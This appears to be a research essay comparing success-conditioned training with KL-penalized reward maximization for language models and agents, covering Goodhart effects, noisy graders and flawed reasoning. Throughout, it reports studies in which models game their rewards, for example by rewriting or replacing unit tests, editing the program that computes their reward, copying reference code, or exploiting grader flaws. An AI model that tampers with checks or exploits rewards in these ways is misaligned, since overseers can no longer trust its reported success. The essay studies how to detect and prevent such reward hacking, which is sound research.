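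Russo's guarantee still holds, since the success rate rises from 90.1 to 100 percent, but the entire gain comes from cheating. An unrestrained reward maximizer would behave the same way.

Russo's check for how much the policy has changed doesn't reveal the problem. After a bad draw, the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 × 99² + 0.99 × 1² = 99. But the check averages over successful episodes, and only one in 901 of those had a bad draw, so the result is 99/901, or about 0.11. This correctly measures the relative gain in success but doesn't show that the policy changed a hundredfold in a rare state. A developer who tested only 100 successful episodes would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no bad draws and measuring no change.

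Measuring the same divergence on fresh attempts by the new policy would give 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. This requires running the policy but not labeling the results. Another precaution is to multiply the action ratios as the episode proceeds and cap the product at $1/P(\text{success})$. That restores the quantilizer bound, but the agent could then cheat after only 1.1 percent of bad draws, and its success rate would stay at about 90.1 percent.

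### The link to reward maximization with a penalty

Conditioning on a fixed success label gives an episode a weight of 1 or 0. A softer version is the exponential weighting that made Marks uneasy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains why, for a model's answers, it amounts to reward maximization with a KL penalty. Let $\beta(x)$ be the old probability of an answer $x$, $r(x)$ its reward, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The reweighted policy is

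$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\beta(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$, substituting this formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The left side is the penalized maximizer's objective. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The two methods therefore have the same solution. Ordinary success conditioning is the special case in which a success has reward 0 and a failure has reward minus infinity.

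The choice of reward and penalty can matter more than whether the method is called conditioning or maximization. Suppose a model answers honestly 99 percent of the time, for a reward of 1 point, and uses an exploit 1 percent of the time, for a reward of 6 points. Exponential reweighting raises the exploit's probability to 60 percent when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 1, but only to 2.7 percent when $\lambda$ is 5.

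*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the identity for distributions over whole episodes. In a deterministic environment, an agent can produce any distribution over the episodes that its actions make possible. In a random environment, reweighting episodes also changes the odds of events that the agent doesn't control, which is the optimism that Levine described. In the cheating example, with a reward of 1 for success and $\lambda = 1$, reweighting whole episodes would lower the share of bad draws from 10 to 4 percent, which no policy can do. A KL-penalized maximizer would still get bad draws 10 percent of the time and would cheat after 2.7 percent of them, whereas the success-conditioned policy cheats after every bad draw. Conditioning can therefore lead to more cheating than penalized maximization, although with a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ the maximizer would cheat after 99.6 percent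 of bad draws.

The identity applies to fully trained models, but real training often stops earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the original model but did not raise the true reward.

### What a high score implies about true value

A target can be too high even if the policy reaches it honestly by the standards of the proxy. Write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

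$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are their standard deviations. When both are 1, the expected true value is half the score. A policy with a target of 4 gets 2 points of real value on average and 2 points of error. If the error's standard deviation is 2, only a fifth of the score is real. Higher targets still bring more true value in both cases.

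Rare, large errors can reverse this. Suppose the score equals the true value except for a bug that adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality. Raising the minimum score from 2 to 4 then increases the share of selected answers with the extra points from about 4 percent to about 97 percent, and lowers the average true value of the selected answers from 2.3 to 0.13.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of conditioning on a high score depends on how common extreme errors are, assuming that true value and error are independent. As the score threshold rises without limit, average true value also rises without limit if true value has no upper limit and extreme errors are sufficiently rare, as in a normal distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, and true value has sufficiently lighter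 tails, average true value falls back to what it was before conditioning, because an extreme score then almost always reflects an extreme error.

Kwa and colleagues found the same distinction for reward maximization with a KL penalty. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and providing no more true value. Replacing maximization with conditioning doesn't remove this problem. Capping the reward can keep the proxy reward from growing without limit, but the bug example shows that a bounded error can still do serious damage.

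To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues also doubted that error and true value are independent in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found that even the reference scores, which stood in for true value, departed from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

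### Where the flaw lies

The answers in the bug example are rare at first. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compared reward flaws that affect rare and common behavior, using five possible outputs with known probabilities and rewards. One proxy reward overrates two rare, poor outputs, while the other overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of the distribution.

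The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The values for success conditioning come from applying Russo's faithful label to Wahi's numbers. Under this label, the chance of counting as a success equals the proxy reward. Wahi uses bounded conditioning to represent a limited change of prompt.

| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | 0.31 | 0.31 |
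| Success conditioning, 1 round | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Success conditioning, 4 rounds | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Success conditioning, 20 rounds | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Exponential reweighting, strongest setting | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 samples | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bounded conditioning, largest change | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the flaw in the reward favors rare outputs, a few rounds of success conditioning more than double the true reward, because good outputs are still much more common than bad ones. More rounds eventually undo most of this gain. When the flaw favors a common output, even one round does harm, and staying close to the original behavior offers little protection because that behavior already includes the bad output. Wahi concludes that no method is safe in itself, and that a method's risk depends on which errors it can reach and how strongly it selects for them.

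### Whether one exploit spreads at once

Marks expected that an agent retraining on its own attempts would adopt a new exploit gradually, while a commenter expected it to switch at once. They disagreed about what a model learns from a single extraordinary episode.

The commenter compared a capable model to an animal that has learned a map of a maze. If the food moves to another arm, that animal can go straight there after finding it once, whereas an animal that has only a habit must slowly unlearn it. The commenter thought large models would increasingly plan this way and could learn of an exploit from a written description without trying it.

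The commenter also feared that one enormous reward would change the target itself. Marks replied that the target comes from stored episodes, which resolves the concern if the developer calculates it that way and the model fits its data.

Marks added that even if the model planned internally, training would favor plans that resemble past episodes with the target reward. Marks accepted that the agent would become dangerous once many of those episodes involved bad behavior.

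The commenter also objected that even an agent with a moderate target might exploit the reward. An exploit that gives the agent complete control over its score might be the most reliable way to reach any target exactly. And an agent that has fallen behind might "go for broke" and use the exploit to catch up.

The cheating example supports this last objection without assuming that the model plans. Cheating rises from 1 episode in 1,000 to 1 in 10 after a single round, because the agent cheats whenever bad luck has made an honest success impossible. Marks's account of gradual spread fits a deterministic environment where successes are reasonably common. In a random environment, an exploit can take over all at once in the situations where nothing else works, while remaining absent elsewhere. Another commenter raised the related problem that actions that each look human can add up to a long-term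 course that no human would follow.

### Experiments with flawed rewards

Direct experimental comparisons are scarce. Carey made one on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing them. Quantilizers learned by imitating only the recordings that scored highest on a flawed reward, while reinforcement learning agents maximized that reward. A car in a valley was rewarded for its distance to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward. In a pinball game, the reward was the score, but Carey counted trapping the ball between two bumpers as cheating.

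The reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance. However, imitating all the recordings worked somewhat better than the quantilizers on the car and pinball tasks. Filtering the recordings by reward clearly helped only the hopping robot, and only when it kept the top 1 percent of 3,835 recordings. Much of the safety therefore came from imitating people, and the filtering added little.

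In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation by language models after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. The models had to edit a program so that it combined given numbers to reach a target, but they could also edit the file that tested the program. The researchers first collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2 percent of these. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, as the policy in the cheating example does after a bad draw.

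After five passes of fine-tuning on these successes, the models almost never cheated. The models then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Those that started cheating did so within 100 training steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training and over 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated at any stage.

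The contrast favors imitation, but it doesn't fairly test conditioning against reward maximization, because the supervised stage used one fixed set of another model's attempts, while the reinforcement learning stage repeatedly used the model's own. Success conditioning becomes REINFORCE when the agent makes new attempts after every gradient step, so repeatedly collecting attempts could account for part of the difference. The supervised stage also contributed to the later cheating. Without it, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues held the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating from 5 to 20 percent, models trained on more cheating generally began to cheat sooner.

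*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) tested repeated filtering more directly with expert iteration, which trains a model on its best-scoring attempts and then collects new ones. When the model could reflect on earlier attempts within an episode and try again, training made it more likely to exploit flawed tasks. In two of three runs, it occasionally altered the program that calculated its reward, although it had never been trained to do so. This never happened when the model had one attempt per episode. Filtering alone therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, which also depends on how the agent collects its attempts.

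Filtered training can also reduce true performance. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 19.6 percent to 15.4 percent after fine-tuning on successes screened by an existing cheating detector, and to 15.9 percent after fine-tuning on a random selection instead. Both training sets still contained cheating.

Other experiments show how quickly reinforcement learning finds such flaws. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on questions about images. Where reinforcement learning earned a higher proxy reward, an unusually large share of its answers were exploits. When the reward for chart questions depended only on the answer's format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

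### When honest success is scarce

The cheating example depends on situations where no honest attempt succeeds, which language models face whenever a problem is too hard for them. *Kevin* (2025) reports that small models asked to write fast code for graphics chips often copied the slower reference program instead. When a model produced no correct code of its own, these copies were probably its only rewarded attempts, so training strongly reinforced them. Starting with a more capable model reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

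Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the effect of scarcity by training two models with GRPO on programming problems and allowing them to rewrite the tests. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs failed even the rewritten versions. They then tried to solve the problems without rewriting the tests, but rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they began replacing the tests with code that always passed, and most of their attempts soon did this.

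Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. Reducing the limit from 50 to 10 made cheating take over sooner in both models. With easier problems, the stronger model kept solving them honestly, while the weaker one still returned to cheating. Success conditioning has the same incentive problem, because when only cheating attempts pass on a problem, every example of that problem in the filtered data is a cheat. No experiment has yet compared how strongly the two methods respond to this incentive when both start from the same model, use the same flawed reward and collect the same number of attempts.

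Developers can also limit reward exploitation in reinforcement learning without switching to conditioning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks exploited the grader 49.8 percent of the time. A stronger KL penalty reduced this but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. A more selective penalty, which kept the model's behavior close to the original only under its default instructions, almost eliminated exploitation and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) discouraged words that the original model would almost never have used in that context. True and proxy rewards then rose together for proxy models of three sizes, even when the trained model had moved so far from the original that a KL penalty no longer prevented exploitation.

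In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. The model's cheating then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78 percent of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. This filtering required checking every training example against the real goal once. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked, and required only a program that detected changes to the files.

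## How much chance matters for language models

Text generation involves much less chance than driving a robot or playing against an opponent. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Choosing a token always leads to the same next state, which is the current text with that token added. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the randomness therefore lies in the model's own choices.

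### Why text is a favorable case

Suppose a model answers a math question correctly 30 percent of the time, and a perfect grader keeps only the correct answers. A new model that fits those answers exactly will get that question right every time, because whether an answer is correct depends only on the tokens the model writes. The delivery robot reached only 56 percent because its success also depended on the weather, which it couldn't control.

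Russo expresses this difference as a factor $M$. For each state, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the successful episodes did. $M$ is the largest of these ratios:

$$M = \sup_s \frac{d_{\pi_+}(s)}{d^+(s)}$$

Russo prints the fraction inverted, but the bound holds only in the form given here. With $M$ included, the earlier limit on the damage from an imperfect fit becomes $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess imitation loss. In the earlier example of an agent that can succeed after a bad draw only by cheating, bad draws occurred in 0.11 percent of the successful episodes but in 10 percent of the new policy's episodes, so $M$ is about 90. The limit for an excess loss of 0.02 is then 95 percentage points. For text, $M$ is 1, so the limit for the same excess loss is 10 percentage points.

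The value of 1 applies to each prompt separately. Across many prompts, filtering overrepresents the easy ones. If a model solves half its prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, nine in ten successful answers are to the easy half. $M$ then rises to 5 because the training data contain so few answers to the hard half. Keeping the same number of answers to every prompt removes the imbalance.

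### Filtering answers and labeling them

Developers usually condition a language model on success by filtering its answers, a method called rejection sampling. The filter can be an automatic test or a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods for training models on preferences.

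Another approach keeps the bad examples but labels them. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored pieces of training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each. When they used the model, they supplied the "good" marker. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. Physical Intelligence's robots use the same method with advantage labels.

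Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, replaced the marker with a written review, such as a comment that an answer is correct but wordy. Their model learns to predict an answer from the question and the review that answer received. To use it, they put a favorable review in front of the question. With exact training, the model's answers follow the familiar Bayes formula, with the review as the outcome.

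In a further stage, the model answers questions conditioned on favorable reviews, a separate model (GPT-5-nano) reviews the answers, and training continues on the answers paired with the reviews they actually got. Luo and colleagues compared this method with success filtering and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. All versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the scores are averages over five sets of math problems.

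| Training | Learns from its own new attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0% |
| Success filtering | No | 30.4% |
| Conditioning on reviews | No | 28.8% |
| GRPO | Yes | 38.4% |
| Success filtering, then GRPO | Yes | 37.1% |
| Conditioning on reviews, then practice | Yes | 38.7% |

The large gap in the table is between methods that learn from new attempts and methods that don't. Conditioning did as well as reward maximization when both could learn this way, which fits Russo's proof that the two become equivalent when the data are always fresh. The model had also learned to respond to the content of the reviews. On one set of problems, it scored 68.5 percent when given a favorable review and 17.1 percent when given a damning one.

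GPT-5-nano gave the review-conditioned model lower scores than the GRPO model, although the two were equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that conditioning avoids exploiting the scorer, but the result comes from a single base model. Conditioning also created a feedback loop when the favorable reviews included praise for brevity. Answers got shorter each round and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed those reviews. The overview *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

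Practice with relabeling is a form of upside-down reinforcement learning, but it is less risky here than on the slippery floor because the only randomness outside the model is in the reviewer's comments. Every practice request is also for a favorable review, so the data don't mix attempts at opposite goals.

### Graders that make mistakes

Chance matters again when the grader is unreliable. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct, and the grader passes 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 27 correct and 14 wrong ones pass, so a model that exactly fits the passing answers is right about 66 percent of the time (27/41).

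If the grader errs at random each time it grades, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. But if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, rounds after the first change nothing, because the model already gives only answers that pass.

| Rounds of filtering | Correct answers, random errors | Correct answers, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
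| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 66% |

Random errors are thus a problem of chance, which repetition can average away, while fixed errors are a flawed definition of success.

Reinforcement learning behaves similarly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with a grader that errs at random. They use Youden's index $J$, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass, which is 0.7 in the example. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, they find that

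$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out whenever $J$ is positive, and take over whenever it is negative. In the positive range, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Training on Python problems with artificial noise showed the predicted switch at $J = 0$.

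For filtering, $J$ alone doesn't determine the size of a step. A grader that passes 50 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones has the same $J$ as one that passes 95 and 50 percent. If 30 percent of answers are correct at the start, one round of filtering raises that to 81 percent with the strict grader and 45 percent with the lenient one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that strictness helps in practice too. In one GRPO experiment with $J$ fixed at 0.3, the score was 16.0 with a grader that mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 with one that mostly accepted wrong programs, compared with 20.8 without grading errors.

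Real graders differ in this way. On a standard set of 500 math problems, a rule that compared final answers rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. One exact round of filtering would raise accuracy from 30 percent to 100 percent with the rule and to 52 percent with the model.

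Gupta and Joshi also report that models can tolerate only some random errors. One model still scored 72 percent on those problems when the rewards for 40 percent of its training questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, although Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that this would only slow learning.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used reinforcement learning to train models on arithmetic problems, with faults deliberately added to an otherwise perfect grader. Random errors mainly delayed learning. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below what error-free training achieved, much as in the right-hand column of the table. When the grader accepted anything containing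 the word "python", the models began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Very few wrong answers passed this grader at the start, so measuring its error rate before training would not have revealed the problem.

Flaws in ordinary tests may be less harmful than these planted faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed three families of models trained on programming problems with weak tests. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any family. In two families it stayed level rather than disappearing, which is what one would expect of fixed errors, because a test that misses a bug once will miss it every time.

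### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can answer correctly by luck even if the grader is perfect. Suppose it works out a four-option question half the time and guesses the other half. If it is right 90 percent of the time when it works out the answer and 25 percent of the time when it guesses, then 22 percent of its correct answers are guesses. Copying these guesses does no harm on the same question, because the same option will be right again. On a new question, however, the model can copy only the habit of guessing.

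Filtering still cuts the share of guesses from 50 to 22 percent. On questions so hard that reasoning succeeds only 5 percent of the time, filtering instead raises that share to 83 percent. Training on outcomes therefore favors sound reasoning only where it succeeds more often than the shortcuts.

Most measurements of this problem come from reinforcement learning, which rewards the same answers that a filter would keep. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning behind three models' correct answers to math problems, and it found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of them. When they trained one model on outcomes, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent. Flaws were most common on questions the model seldom got right, as expected from the guessing example. Treating flawed answers as failures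 slowed early progress but led to higher scores on a mathematics competition. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed answers help the model learn at first but hinder it later.

Some correct answers that look lucky come from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe solutions that wander and then jump to the correct result without deriving it. They asked the model for only the answer to the same problems. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83 percent of the problems with such jumps, and for 63 percent of those with other flaws. They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. The share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Those rates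 are for deliberately difficult cases. Rewarding solutions according to a rubric written for each problem reduced the jumps by 71 percent.

Training on outcomes can also make a model's reasoning matter less to its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer would change. On 19 of 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training on outcomes, and on 17 it became harder for another model to reach the answer from the reasoning alone. Where the reasoning scored low on both tests, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), accuracy on questions about images rose from 51 to 54 percent over training, while the share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning rose from 6 to 19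 percent in the later stages.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the opposing view, as its title states. It used a model to check each chain of reasoning three times. If a single check wrongly approves 20 percent of bad reasoning and the checks are independent, all three will approve only 0.8 percent of it. But independence is doubtful when one model does all the checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that even nine different leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

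There is less evidence about filtering itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning that reached correct conclusions brought almost no improvement. Reinforcement learning mostly restored accuracy, but one model stopped writing any reasoning. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied hard problems that a model sometimes solved during reinforcement learning. The model never improved on about half of them, and its correct answers to those problems often rested on incoherent steps. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from another source didn't close the gap either.

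Yu and colleagues found two fixes that made the reasoning matter more. One was to give the model a few good worked examples before reinforcement learning, and the other was to reward it directly for reasoning that mattered, which did not reduce accuracy. For filtering, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) samples four solutions to each question and favors questions on which the retained solutions agree. Four random guesses among four options would all agree only once in 64 times, so this removes most lucky guesses, but it doesn't remove memorized answers, which would agree every time.

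### Tools, users and other agents

Once a model can search the web, run programs or talk to people, its next state includes replies it didn't write. Suppose a support agent can either guess what a customer wants, which works 60 percent of the time, or ask first, which works 90 percent of the time because the other 10 percent of customers leave when asked. If it does each half the time, it succeeds in 75 percent of conversations. Conditioning on success raises this to 78 percent, whereas it would reach 100 percent on a question where only the model's words matter. Every guess in the transcripts of successful conversations was right, but the agent's new guesses will still be right only 60 percent of the time.

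Stricter filters can make the agent worse here. If the developer kept only conversations solved in a single reply, all of them would be guesses, and the agent would drop to 60 percent. This is the same error as giving the gambling policy a target of 5.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) nevertheless describes success filtering as standard for such agents. *BrowserAgent* (2025) applies it to web browsing and reports strong results. *Marathoner* gave its teacher model network access in every task, so any of the successes it kept could have depended on what the network happened to return.

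Comparisons with reinforcement learning are few and mixed. *R³L* (2026) reports that RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best samples, scored 0.826 on simulated household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 0.720. On school math problems, RAFT scored 0.434 and GRPO 0.474. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RAFT scored 0.914 on the household tasks and 0.884 on the math problems, so it did worst where the small model produced few successes to learn from. Repeating the filter doesn't reliably help. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a second round took one version of an agent from 72.0 to 70.0 percent and another from 68.5 to 74.5 percent. With 200 test scenarios, each figure is uncertain by about 6 points.

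None of these results separates an agent's skill from luck in the replies it received. That would take an experiment that varied only the randomness of the replies. The effect of grading errors on the training of agents is also unexplored. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of it, only audits of the graders. In one audit, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the software tasks sampled.

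Developers have tried to repair language agents by judging individual steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* starts from failed attempts, and in a sample of 20, at most 24 percent of the steps were mistakes. A critic model marks the steps worth learning from, and training uses only those. This could correct for bad luck, since a sensible question would stay in the data even if the customer then left. *EvoCUA* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, devotes more attempts to tasks that are hard for the agent, which also counters the tilt toward easy prompts. A judge model then removes redundant steps from successful attempts. When replies vary, a judge that sees only successes might remove checks that would have saved an unlucky attempt, because a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary looks redundant afterward.

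Averaging the outcomes of many attempts that reached the same point would separate luck from judgment more directly. But two conversations are rarely identical after the first few replies, so a value model would have to estimate the average from similar situations, as it does for robots. Its estimates would become outdated if the other party adapted.
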